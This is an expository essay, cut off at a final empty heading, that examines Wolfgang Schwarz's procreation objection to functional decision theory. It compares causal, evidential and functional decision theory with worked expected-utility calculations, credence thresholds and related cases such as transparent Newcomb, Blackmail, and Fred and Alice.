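# The procreation problem and functional decision theory

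## The procreation case and the decision theories it compares

The procreation problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose between options. A person has to decide whether to have children. They expect to be miserable with children, and they believe their father faced the same decision and made it by following functional decision theory (FDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presented the procreation case as an objection to FDT.

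### The case

In Schwarz's case, someone (the chooser) is wondering whether to procreate and knows for sure that doing so would make their life miserable. This would make the choice easy, except that the chooser's father followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, he would quite likely have had no children, and the chooser would not exist. The chooser says, "I highly value existing (even miserably existing)". So from the chooser's point of view it is better if FDT recommends procreating, and Schwarz concludes that it does. A chooser who follows this recommendation has children and is miserable.

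The later argument leans heavily on what exactly the story stipulates, so the stipulations are worth setting out.

- Children would make the chooser miserable. The chooser is certain of this, and Schwarz mentions no compensating benefit.
- The chooser has reason to believe that the father faced the exact same choice and that he followed FDT. This is a belief with some support, short of knowledge. When a commenter in 2022 took it as given that the father really had faced the same choice, Schwarz replied that he had not written that.
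- The chooser values even a miserable existence above no existence. Schwarz leaves the top of the ranking unstated, but the misery only counts against procreating if a childless life would be better, so the order runs from a childless life, through a miserable life with children, down to never having existed.

Schwarz also makes the link between the generations probabilistic. If FDT recommended refraining, he writes, there is "a significant probability" that the chooser would not exist. He later told a commenter that he meant none of the cases in the post to be deterministic. He adds that the chooser's existence slightly confirms the hypothesis about the father, since the father evidently decided to procreate.

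Schwarz's post grew out of a referee report. A philosophy journal had sent him the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and he recommended that they resubmit after major revisions. The editors, who had already been through one round of revisions, rejected it. Schwarz does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining ground among academic philosophers. The procreation case comes before the complaints he reprints from the report, in the part of the post where he explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. He uses it to challenge the claim that people who follow FDT do better than people who follow its rivals. In this story, he writes, they have a much worse life than people who follow CDT.

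### Three ways of supposing that you do something

CDT, EDT and FDT have a good deal in common. All of them tell an agent to maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, list the outcomes it might lead to, give each a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and add up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

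EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where *a* is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *x* stands for whatever the agent has observed. The disagreement sits in the hooked arrow. To evaluate an act you have to imagine performing it, and there is more than one way to imagine that, depending on which other things you allow to change along with the act.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you hear that she took the $1, you will suspect she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Suppose instead that she took the $100, and you ask what would have happened had she taken the $1. She would have been $99 worse off. The first case treats her act as evidence about the world, while the second changes the act and works out the effects.

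According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should perform the act that has the highest expected utility given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes the good outcomes associated with it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should perform the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

FDT's method is similar to CDT's, but the agent imagines changing the output of her decision function rather than her act. This function is a rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She considers each possible output, supposes that everything that depends on it changes too, and picks the output with the best outcome. The difference from CDT matters when the same function is also computed elsewhere, for example by a copy of the agent or by someone predicting her.

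In symbols, with V for the utility the agent ends up with and E for its expected value, the quantities to maximise are:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one item by hand in a diagram of what depends on what, then letting the change run forward along the arrows while everything else stays fixed. CDT applies this operation to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of the decision function, given the agent's beliefs P, her diagram G and her observation *x*. EDT and CDT condition on *x* as a fact about the world, whereas FDT uses it only as an input to the function. This difference produces most of what people find strange about FDT.

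In everyday choices, the formulas give the same answer because the only things correlated with your act are things it causes. They can give different answers when the act is correlated with something it doesn't cause. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill sorts the theories by how they treat such correlations: CDT counts none of them, EDT counts all of them, and FDT counts only those that would be different if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

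### Two calculators

FDT therefore needs a way to pick out the right correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. If two calculators far apart both compute 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have hit the circuitry. Neither calculator influences the other; they agree because they are computing the same function. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function, so supposing a different output for one means supposing it for the other.

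Any two calculators on Earth have common ancestors, but calculators don't need a shared history to agree. One built by aliens on the far side of the universe who had worked out arithmetic for themselves would match just as well. Matches that are only coincidence do not count as dependence. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green. Ordinary causal dependence does count, as a special case. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows, for example, would have written something else if it had shown something else.

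A decision function that returns one act on a given input could not have returned another, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled anything but 7336. FDT therefore requires the agent to reason about what would follow from an impossible, or *counterpossible*, supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this.

In the procreation case, the chooser and the father play the role that the calculators played earlier. Each had to decide whether to have children. According to Schwarz, if both follow FDT, then supposing that FDT recommends refraining means supposing that the father, a generation earlier, also refrained.

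### The boxes you can see into

In the older literature, the case most similar to the procreation case is a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only B. Otherwise, she left it empty. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must choose whether to take both or only B.

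Most philosophers think the agent should take both boxes, and CDT and EDT agree. She can see the million in box B, so taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only B is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both because her choice cannot affect what is in the box. EDT prescribes taking only B in the original puzzle, where B is opaque, but here her choice gives her no evidence about what B contains, because she already knows.

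FDT prescribes taking only B because this has the higher expected payoff. If the agent's decision function outputs "take only B" when she sees two full boxes, then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this and filled B, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly left B empty, so she sees an empty box, takes both, and gets $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,010. If the function instead outputs "take both", then with probability 0.99 B is empty and she gets $1,000, and with probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly filled B and she gets $1,001,000. The expected payoff is then $11,000.

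These sums include scenarios in which box B is empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. She uses what she sees only to identify the output she is choosing, which is the one her function gives on seeing two full boxes. She then rates the possible outputs as if she had not yet looked, which makes her choice *updateless*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no signal travels back in time. An agent who follows FDT thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while a good prediction of that act stays the same.

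Defenders of FDT give several arguments for taking one box even when the contents are visible. A CDT or EDT agent, if warned in advance, would bind herself to take one box, and if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it ought to be rational to act predictably as though you had. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, since she does worse if she sees the contents. Defenders also point to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver, very good at spotting lies, offers a lift in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. Yet many people think paying is rational, and the case has the same structure as the one with the boxes. Defenders put most weight on the argument that followers of FDT nearly always find a full box, while followers of the other theories nearly always find an empty one.

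Schwarz grants that people who take one box mostly leave richer. He shares the traditional view that being irrational is profitable in this situation, but that this doesn't make the choice rational. Whatever is in the box, you get $1,000 more by taking both. He also doubts that FDT does better at all when comparing people who see the same boxes, since among those who see a million, the ones who take both boxes get more.

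Schwarz's case parallels the box problem. The chooser's existence corresponds to the full box, a good the chooser already has when making the decision. The father's decision corresponds to the predictor's, which has also already been made. Having children, which would make the chooser miserable, corresponds to giving up the $1,000. Under CDT and EDT, the chooser can take their own existence as given and weigh only the misery. Under FDT, on Schwarz's reading, the chooser has to weigh the misery against the prospect of never having been born, even though they already exist.

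The two cases differ in a way that matters to Schwarz. The predictor studies this particular agent and responds to what she would do, whereas the father made his own decision, by the same theory, for his own reasons. Schwarz could accept, up to a point, comparing agents in a way that takes into account how their own dispositions affect the situations they end up in. But FDT has the agent suppose something about what FDT recommends in general, to anyone in that position, and Schwarz offers the procreation case to show that this leads to stranger results than it does in the case with the boxes.

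Heighn and commenters under Schwarz's post dispute that the verdict "procreate" shows FDT to be false. In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn argues that the comparison between FDT and CDT is unfair because a chooser who follows FDT has a father with the same decision theory and a chooser who follows CDT does not, so they face different problems. The commenters argue that the story contradicts itself, because a father who followed FDT in the same circumstances would have had no reason to procreate, and the chooser would not exist.

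## What each theory recommends, with numbers

Schwarz tells the procreation story without numbers. Heighn supplies some in another post, *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, where a life without children is worth 1,000,000 to the chooser and a life with children 100,000. He gives no separate figure for never having existed, but his calculations work only if it is worth zero, which is open to dispute. These values match the story's ranking of the outcomes.

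Write "alive" for the observation that the chooser exists and faces this decision, and let *a* be either procreating or refraining. The quantities that Yudkowsky and Soares define then become:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = alive, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = alive)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, alive) = a))

### Why CDT and EDT recommend refraining

CDT holds the father's decision fixed, because he made it before the chooser was born and nothing the chooser does now can affect it. The chooser is therefore alive either way. Refraining is worth 1,000,000 and procreating is worth 100,000, so CDT recommends refraining. The calculation is the same whichever theory the father followed.

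CDT would give the same advice to a chooser who somehow ignored the evidence of their own existence. If this chooser assigns probability *p* to existing, refraining is worth *p* × 1,000,000 and procreating is worth *p* × 100,000, because neither act changes *p*. Refraining is therefore worth ten times as much for any *p* above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. Their CDT agent, Carl, doesn't need to know the probability that box B is full, because taking both boxes gets him $1,000 more whatever it is.

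Because EDT counts every correlation between an act and the world, you might expect it to treat refraining as evidence that the father refrained too, and so that the chooser was never born. Refraining would then be bad news, just as taking both boxes is when box B is opaque.

But the chooser already knows that they were born, and EDT takes this into account before it compares the acts, so the probability that they exist is 1 whether they refrain or procreate. Refraining can still be evidence that the father didn't follow FDT, or that he followed it and had a child by accident. This doesn't affect the payoff, which depends only on whether the chooser exists and whether they have children. EDT therefore compares 1,000,000 with 100,000, just as CDT does, and recommends refraining.

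Dropping the observation from EDT's formula wouldn't change this, because someone has to exist in order to refrain, so conditioning on refraining already implies that the chooser exists. To get a different answer, you would have to condition on something other than the act. The post *conditioning on conditionals* discusses one such option. It describes a basic EDT agent as updating on her observations and then conditioning on each act she could take. An updateless EDT agent doesn't update on her observations, and instead conditions on the fact that she takes a certain act if she makes a certain observation. "If the chooser is alive, they refrain" could be true of someone who was never born, so learning that it was true could be bad news if the choices of father and child were correlated. The formula above is for the basic version.

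EDT would recommend procreating if the chooser were certain of procreating. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that EDT does not consider acts to which the agent gives probability 0, so procreating would be the only option left. The chooser could be certain if the father's decision always matched the chooser's, because being alive would then prove that the chooser was going to procreate. In Schwarz's story the link is looser, so both acts keep some probability. Schwarz also objects to the stipulation. It seems to assume that an act with probability 0 has an undefined expected utility, which many people since Kolmogorov have disputed, and that any defined expected utility is better than an undefined one, which he sees no reason to believe.

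### Does FDT's formula condition on what the chooser sees?

In FDT's formula, the observation appears only as an input to the function, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is deliberate. An FDT agent responds to new information by changing which variable she intervenes on. If she sees a full box, she asks what her function should output on the input "full", and if she sees an empty box, she asks the same about "empty".

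One line in their paper suggests otherwise. In the transparent-boxes problem, their expression for Fiona, the FDT agent, includes the term "OBS = full" next to the intervention. If Fiona really conditioned on seeing a full box, she would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

But their later sums include cases in which Fiona finds box B empty, which a calculation conditional on a full box would exclude. They also write, just before the expression, that Fiona does not react to observations by conditioning. The extra term looks like a slip, so the general formula, which lacks it, is the one to use.

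The later literature fits this reading. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT agents as considering which output of their decision function would produce the best outcome, and does not mention conditioning in that description. It also presents FDT as a generalization of the "updateless decision theory" that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to choose between policies, each of which specifies what to do on every possible observation. This matters in some problems with several agents, but it makes little difference here, because the chooser can act on only one observation, that of being alive.

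FDT's calculation doesn't treat the chooser's existence as settled, so it needs two more probabilities: that the chooser exists if FDT outputs "procreate", and that they exist if it outputs "refrain". The theory doesn't supply these. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of her function, and they call constructing such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In an October 2022 reply to a commenter, Schwarz complained that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations while FDT is still only a sketch. He stood by what he had written about Procreation but was willing to be corrected if someone showed him a proper application of the theory.

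### Heighn's figures

Heighn gets round this by stipulating the probabilities. If FDT recommends procreating, the chooser exists with probability 0.99. He doesn't state the probability for the other case, but his result implies that it is 0.01. FDT then gives:

- procreate: 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000
- refrain: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Adding the values for the other two theories, of which Heighn works out only CDT's, gives the following comparison.

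| Theory | Value of refraining | Value of procreating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | refrain |
| EDT | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | refrain |
| FDT | 10,000 | 99,000 | procreate |

On Heighn's figures, the CDT chooser refrains and can expect 1,000,000, while the FDT chooser procreates and can expect 99,000, so the gap is 901,000. He writes instead that CDT "makes $990,000 more than FDT" in this problem, perhaps because he subtracted the 10,000 that FDT assigns to refraining, the option an FDT chooser turns down.

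The 901,000 gap is slightly odd because the CDT figure assumes the chooser exists, while the FDT figure includes a one per cent chance that they never do. Between two living choosers, the gap is 900,000. Its size doesn't affect Heighn's argument, because he accepts that FDT choosers have the worse life in this problem and disputes what follows from that.

Heighn's choice of probabilities matters more. If never existing counts as zero, FDT recommends procreating only when it makes the chooser more than ten times as likely to exist as refraining does, because the childless life is worth ten times as much as the miserable one. Heighn's probabilities differ by a factor of 99, which easily meets this condition. But Schwarz wrote only that if FDT recommended refraining, there would be "a significant probability" that the chooser didn't exist. If that probability were 0.5, refraining would be worth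 500,000 under FDT, about five times as much as procreating. With these utilities, FDT recommends having children only if refraining would mean a more than 90 per cent chance of never having existed.

### How sure the chooser has to be about the father

That chance depends heavily on how confident the chooser is that the father followed FDT, which Heighn does not state separately. Neither he nor Schwarz calculates how confident the chooser would have to be, so the calculation below is not theirs, though it uses Heighn's utilities and his 0.99.

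Let *q* be the chooser's credence that the father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Assume the following:

- If FDT recommends procreating, a father who followed FDT has this child with probability 0.99.
- If FDT recommends refraining, a father who followed FDT does not have this child.
- A father of any other kind has this child with probability 0.5, whatever FDT recommends.
- Never existing has a value of 0.

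The two expected utilities under FDT are then:

EU(procreate) = [0.99*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] × 100,000

EU(refrain) = 0.5(1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

The second line has no term for an FDT father because, on that supposition, he had no child. Procreating comes out ahead when

99,000*q* + 50,000(1 − *q*) > 500,000(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to 99,000*q* > 450,000(1 − *q*), and so to *q* > 450/549, or about 0.82. The chooser has to think it at least four and a half times as likely as not that the father followed FDT. The table shows how the recommendation changes with *q*.

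| Credence *q* that the father followed FDT | Value of procreating | Value of refraining | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 0 | procreate |
| 0.9 | 94,100 | 50,000 | procreate |
| 0.8 | 89,200 | 100,000 | refrain |
| 0.5 | 74,500 | 250,000 | refrain |

The threshold is high because of the cases in which the father did not follow FDT. In half of those cases, the chooser is born whatever FDT recommends, so by having children he loses 900,000 and gains nothing. The benefit of having children outweighs that loss only if an FDT father is much more likely than any other kind.

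Other assumptions move the threshold. In general, FDT recommends procreating when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*r* / *e*) × (*A* − *B*) / *B*

where *e* is the probability that a father who followed FDT, and was told to procreate, has this child, *r* is the same probability for any other father, *A* is the value of the childless life and *B* that of the miserable one. If the misery is worse, so that *B* is only 10,000, the threshold goes up to 0.98. If it is milder and *B* is 500,000, the threshold goes down to about 0.34. Allowing an FDT father who was told to refrain a one per cent chance of having the child anyway only raises the original threshold from 0.82 to 0.83.

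The threshold depends only on the ratio of *r* to *e*. No couple has anything like a 99 per cent chance of producing one particular person, but the real chance is minute for every kind of father, and dividing both probabilities by a billion leaves the threshold unchanged.

The ratio *r* is harder to estimate, and the 0.5 used above is a placeholder. A father who followed CDT or EDT and faced the same choice would have refrained. If all the alternatives to an FDT father were like that, *r* would be close to zero, and even a small credence in an FDT father would be enough for FDT to recommend procreating. But many fathers never consult a decision theory about having children, and many expect to enjoy it. The more weight the chooser gives to such fathers, the higher *r* is. At *r* = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.48, and at *r* = 0.9 it is about 0.89.

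Schwarz can still make the objection by stipulating that the chooser is nearly certain the father followed FDT. But his phrase "reason to believe" is too weak to support his verdict. A chooser who was 60 per cent confident that the father followed FDT would have reason to believe it, yet under the assumptions above FDT would advise them not to have children, as CDT and EDT do.

### What the chooser's existence reveals about the father

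Schwarz's word for how far the chooser's existence confirms that the father followed FDT is "incrementally". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on this. Suppose that FDT does recommend procreating. Then

P(father followed FDT | alive) = 0.99*q* / [0.99*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)]

A chooser who starts with a probability of 0.5 that their father followed FDT ends up at about 0.66. One who starts at 0.8 ends up at about 0.89, and one who starts at 0.9 ends up at about 0.95. These increases seem incremental. The evidence roughly doubles the odds in favour of an FDT father, because such a father is about twice as likely to have had this child.

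The chooser's existence confirms that their father followed FDT only on the assumption that FDT recommends procreating. If FDT recommends refraining, a father who followed it would have had no child, so the chooser's existence rules him out. Even if such a father had a one per cent chance of having the child anyway, a chooser who started with a credence of 0.8 that their father followed FDT would drop to about 0.07. The credence of a chooser who hasn't yet worked out what FDT recommends falls between these cases. For them, being alive is evidence for an FDT father only if they think it at least slightly more likely than not that FDT recommends procreating.

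This raises the question of whether to compare the threshold with the credence before this update or after it, which can change the answer. A chooser who starts at 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.82 and should refrain. If they update to 0.89 first, they are above it, and FDT's calculation gives about 93,500 for procreating and 56,000 for refraining.

The credence should be the one from before the update, because FDT's formula uses the chooser's existence only as an input to the function. The calculation also already weights each kind of father by the probability that he had this child, so using the updated credence would count the same evidence twice. If *q* = 0.8 and FDT recommends procreating, a living chooser with an FDT father gets a weight of 0.792 and a living chooser with another kind of father gets 0.1. The first is 89 per cent of the total, the same figure that Bayes' theorem gives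 for the updated credence.

Updating first also makes the recommendation circular, because the chooser has to assume what FDT recommends in order to update. If a chooser who starts at 0.9 assumes that FDT recommends procreating, their credence in an FDT father rises to 0.95, and procreating comes out best. If they assume that it recommends refraining, their credence falls to zero, and refraining comes out best. Both assumptions lead back to themselves in this way for any starting credence above about 0.70. The formula gives only one answer if the chooser uses their credence from before the update.

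"Before the update" here means only before the chooser takes their own existence into account. Schwarz gives the chooser some other reason to think the father followed FDT, and *q* should reflect it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat their own examples the same way, putting the description of the problem, such as the predictor's accuracy, into the agent's starting probabilities and treating only what she sees in the boxes as an observation. A real chooser would find this distinction hard to draw, since they learned everything they know about their father after they were born.

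## The argument that functional decision theory gives absurd advice

Schwarz leaves his readers to fill in the argument behind the procreation case, but it has to run roughly as follows.

1. The chooser exists.
2. Nothing the chooser does now can change that.
3. Now that the chooser exists, refraining gives them a better life than procreating.
4. When your options can't change what has already happened, the rational choice is the one that leaves you best off from here. So the chooser should refrain.
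5. FDT recommends procreating.
6. So FDT is wrong about what the chooser should do.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Schwarz defends it most plainly with another example from the same post, Blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You know you will never be in this position again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since avoiding the threat "isn't on the table" once it has arrived. In a 2020 comment he made the general point that the circumstances that led to a situation are usually irrelevant to which choice is right.

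MacAskill defends a similar principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that if you know what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. The chooser is unsure what theory their father followed, but nothing they are unsure of affects what either act would bring them, so the principle covers their case, or very nearly.

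Both sides accept that refraining gives the chooser a better life. Heighn also accepts that FDT recommends procreating, though a commenter under *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* was less sure. The commenter suggested that the father might have followed FDT and made a mistake, and questioned how closely the two decisions match. If they match loosely enough, the objection does not arise. A few defenders deny that the chooser can take their own existence for granted, but most of the dispute is about whether the past should count once you can no longer affect it.

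The blogger omnizoid and Heighn debated on the forum LessWrong whether FDT gives absurd advice. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid argues that FDT is a fine account of what type of agent you would want to be but a terrible account of what it is wise to do. In his example, a being creates only those people who it predicts will cut off their own legs. You already exist, and cutting off your legs would do nobody any good, so omnizoid thinks you should keep them, even though people disposed to keep them rarely get to exist.

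Heighn, in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, argues that asking whether an act is wise is the same as asking whether you should want to be the type of agent who performs it, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. He adds that your procedure makes the decision more than once, because it also runs in the predictor's head before you exist. Omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, replies that you only make decisions after you exist, when there is no longer any chance that you won't exist.

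### What a designer would build

You can test Heighn's claim by asking what type of agent a designer would build. Schwarz raises this question himself. He says that counting the effects of an agent's own dispositions amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to get the most utility over its lifetime. In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn largely agrees with that standard, because he wants FDT to be a decision theory for advanced AI.

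For the transparent boxes, the designer would build an agent who takes only box B. The predictor examines this agent, so it will usually put the million in box B if the agent is disposed to take only that box. In the leg case, the creator likewise looks at how this particular person would act, so a designer who wanted them to exist would make them a leg-cutter. In both cases omnizoid and Heighn agree about which agent does better, and disagree only about whether that agent's act is rational.

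In the procreation case the designer has no such reason. Suppose the designer fixes the chooser's disposition even before the father decides. The father consults his own theory and doesn't look at what his child would do, so the child's chance of being born, *p*, is the same whichever disposition the designer picks. On Heighn's values, a child disposed to refrain can expect *p* × 1,000,000, and one disposed to procreate can expect *p* × 100,000.

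Heighn's principle doesn't lead to FDT's verdict here. If you should do whatever the best type of agent would do, and the best type for this chooser is one who refrains, then the chooser should refrain.

FDT recommends procreating because it evaluates that option by supposing that everyone who follows FDT, including the chooser's father, is advised to procreate. The chooser therefore counts their own existence as a benefit of procreating, though it results from the advice their father received.

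Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a more modest supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". That could be true or false, so it isn't counterpossible. He doesn't try it on the procreation case, but you would refrain there, because supposing that you are the kind of person who refrains leaves your father exactly as he was. In Newcomb's problem, supposing that you are the kind of agent who takes only box B means supposing that the predictor saw this and filled B, so you take one box, as FDT recommends. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss an existing theory along these general lines, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

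This makes the procreation case a better objection than Blackmail. A defender of FDT can answer Blackmail with Parfit's hitchhiker, who shouldn't pay the driver if the past never matters. But someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because the driver could read their disposition can still think the chooser should refrain from procreating, since nobody read the chooser's disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use a similar test. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and the other to give up smoking in a story where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Each takes effect before the predictor has made her prediction or the cancer has spread. The agent would accept the first because it makes the box more likely to be full, and turn down the second because it doesn't make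 cancer any less likely. They conclude that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters to decisions. If the agent were offered a commitment to have children that took effect before the father decided, she would turn it down, since the father doesn't know about it and wouldn't respond to it if he did. So by this test the father is like the lesion rather than the predictor.

A defender can object that the test is too narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, who reasons identically in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A designer who could set only one of them, with the other already fixed, would build a defector and gain an extra $1,000. Yet cooperating is one of FDT's more attractive recommendations,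 and EDT also recommends it.

The father is more like this twin than like a predictor, since he makes his own choice by the same reasoning. Anyone who thinks that twins should cooperate already gives some weight to shared reasoning, so they can't dismiss the father just because he never examined the chooser. They can still object that the twin's choice is unknown, whereas the chooser knows what the father chose, because the chooser is alive.

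### Who does better on average

An early commenter on the post argued in January 2019 that FDT only loses in situations that can't happen. A perfect predictor never threatens someone who won't pay, so nobody ever has to refuse. If the predictor is imperfect, these situations can happen but are rare, and FDT still does better on average. Schwarz replied that he had meant the versions with an unreliable predictor, where CDT agents could in fact do better. He agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a whole population.

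But he doesn't think this average is the right test. He would rather judge the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, though he admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better. A few hours later he added in a postscript that, in the procreation case, he didn't "even see a meaningful statistical sense" in which FDT agents do better.

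The table uses figures from the earlier sections to illustrate his point, and it counts people in two ways. The first count includes only people in the position the story describes, who see a full box or are alive. The second also includes people who find box B empty or are never born, with never existing counted as zero. All the fathers follow FDT and have this child with probability 0.99.

| Average result | Take only box B | Take both boxes | Have children | Refrain |
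|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see a full box, or who are alive | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone, including those who find B empty or are never born | 990,010 | 11,000 | 99,000 | 990,000 |

In the box problem, which choice does better depends on whom you count, but in the procreation problem refraining does better either way. Comparing whole families can favour FDT, because a father who followed CDT and expected misery would have had no children. But that compares people with different kinds of father, and in Schwarz's story every chooser has the same kind.

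### Fred and Alice

Schwarz later added a note to the post pointing readers to further cases in which CDT agents do better. One of them, in a comment below the post, is probably the story of Fred and Alice. A commenter who signs as "D" came up with that story in May 2020, and Schwarz tidied it up in his reply.

On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back and convinces Fred of the following. Before paying him, she read the paper on FDT and concluded that if she gave him $20 and later asked for $9 back, FDT would recommend that he return it. This amused her so much that she gave him the $20. If she had concluded that FDT recommended keeping the money, she would have given him $10.

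Fred has $20 in his pocket. If he pays $9 he is left with $11, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping it all. Under FDT, Fred reasons that if FDT recommends keeping the money, Alice probably gave him $10, and if it recommends paying, she probably gave him $20 and he ends up with $11. Since $11 is more than $10, FDT recommends paying.

The margin is small, so Alice has to be good at working out what FDT recommends. Neither D nor Schwarz says how good. Suppose she gets it right with probability *r*, and only asks for money back if she has paid the full $20. Then returning the money is worth 11*r* + 10(1 − *r*) to an FDT agent, and keeping it is worth 10*r* + 20(1 − *r*). Returning it is worth more when *r* is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

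Alice has the same role as the father in the procreation problem. She acts on what FDT recommends, and D stressed that she needn't know that Fred follows it. If Fred followed CDT, she would have given him the same $20 and he would have kept it. Following FDT therefore costs him $9, and a designer who wanted him to prosper would build him to keep the money. But nobody's existence is at stake, so we don't have to put a value on never having been born or wonder whether Fred is real.

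The story's dullness helps the objection. D suspected that the wording of Newcomb's problem makes taking one box sound right, because people who are too greedy miss out on a huge gift, as in children's stories. At least in D's version, Fred has earned his money by walking Alice's dog, so greed isn't involved. But the story also has a weakness, since giving back $9 to someone who was generous with you looks quite decent. To find the case convincing, you have to remember that Fred cares only about the money.

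In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Omnizoid, who also blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives another case that avoids the problem of existence. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor wakes you only if a simulation of you suggests that you will cut off your leg thirty years later. The predictor is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Omnizoid takes FDT to recommend cutting off the leg. Losing a leg is worse than paying $9, but the objection is closer to the transparent boxes. The predictor simulates you, so it woke you because you are disposed to cut off your leg.

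### Newcomb's Revenge

The same note refers readers to a later blog post for "an even more obvious case". This is almost certainly *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, where Schwarz describes a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There are two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 in it and an opaque one, and you can take both or only the opaque one. A demon has tried to find out what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She has left the opaque box empty if she thinks you would take one box there, and put a million dollars in it if she thinks you would take both.

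Everybody should take both boxes here, and Schwarz said in a 2023 comment that everybody would. People disposed to take one box in the original problem, including FDT agents, get $1,000, and people disposed to take two get $1,001,000.

Schwarz uses this case to argue that we shouldn't all turn ourselves into one-boxers as a precaution. He agrees that if you know a Newcomb problem is coming, and the predictor hasn't yet made her prediction, you should bind yourself to take one box if you can. But he doesn't count carrying out that plan later, like an automaton, as deciding. If you don't know what is coming, you might meet the original demon or the vengeful one. He sees no way to tell which is more likely, and a designer couldn't tell either.

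A commenter replied that the original problem is common and the reverse is rare. On this view, people constantly judge your character to decide how far to trust you, much as Newcomb's predictor does, but hardly anyone sets out to punish the trustworthy. Schwarz thought this might hold if people cared only about things like money and prison years, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. In 2018 he had made the related suggestion that, if he had to design an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. If the agent also had some pride, blackmailers would leave it alone even if it didn't follow FDT.

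FDT gives sensible advice in Newcomb's Revenge, since it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The case shows more obviously than Procreation that FDT agents can end up poorer, which counts against the claim that they generally do better. But Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this. They make the claim about problems whose outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem, and the vengeful demon pays people for how they would behave in a different one. The charge of absurd advice still rests on cases like Procreation and Fred and Alice.

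### Is the intuition worth anything?

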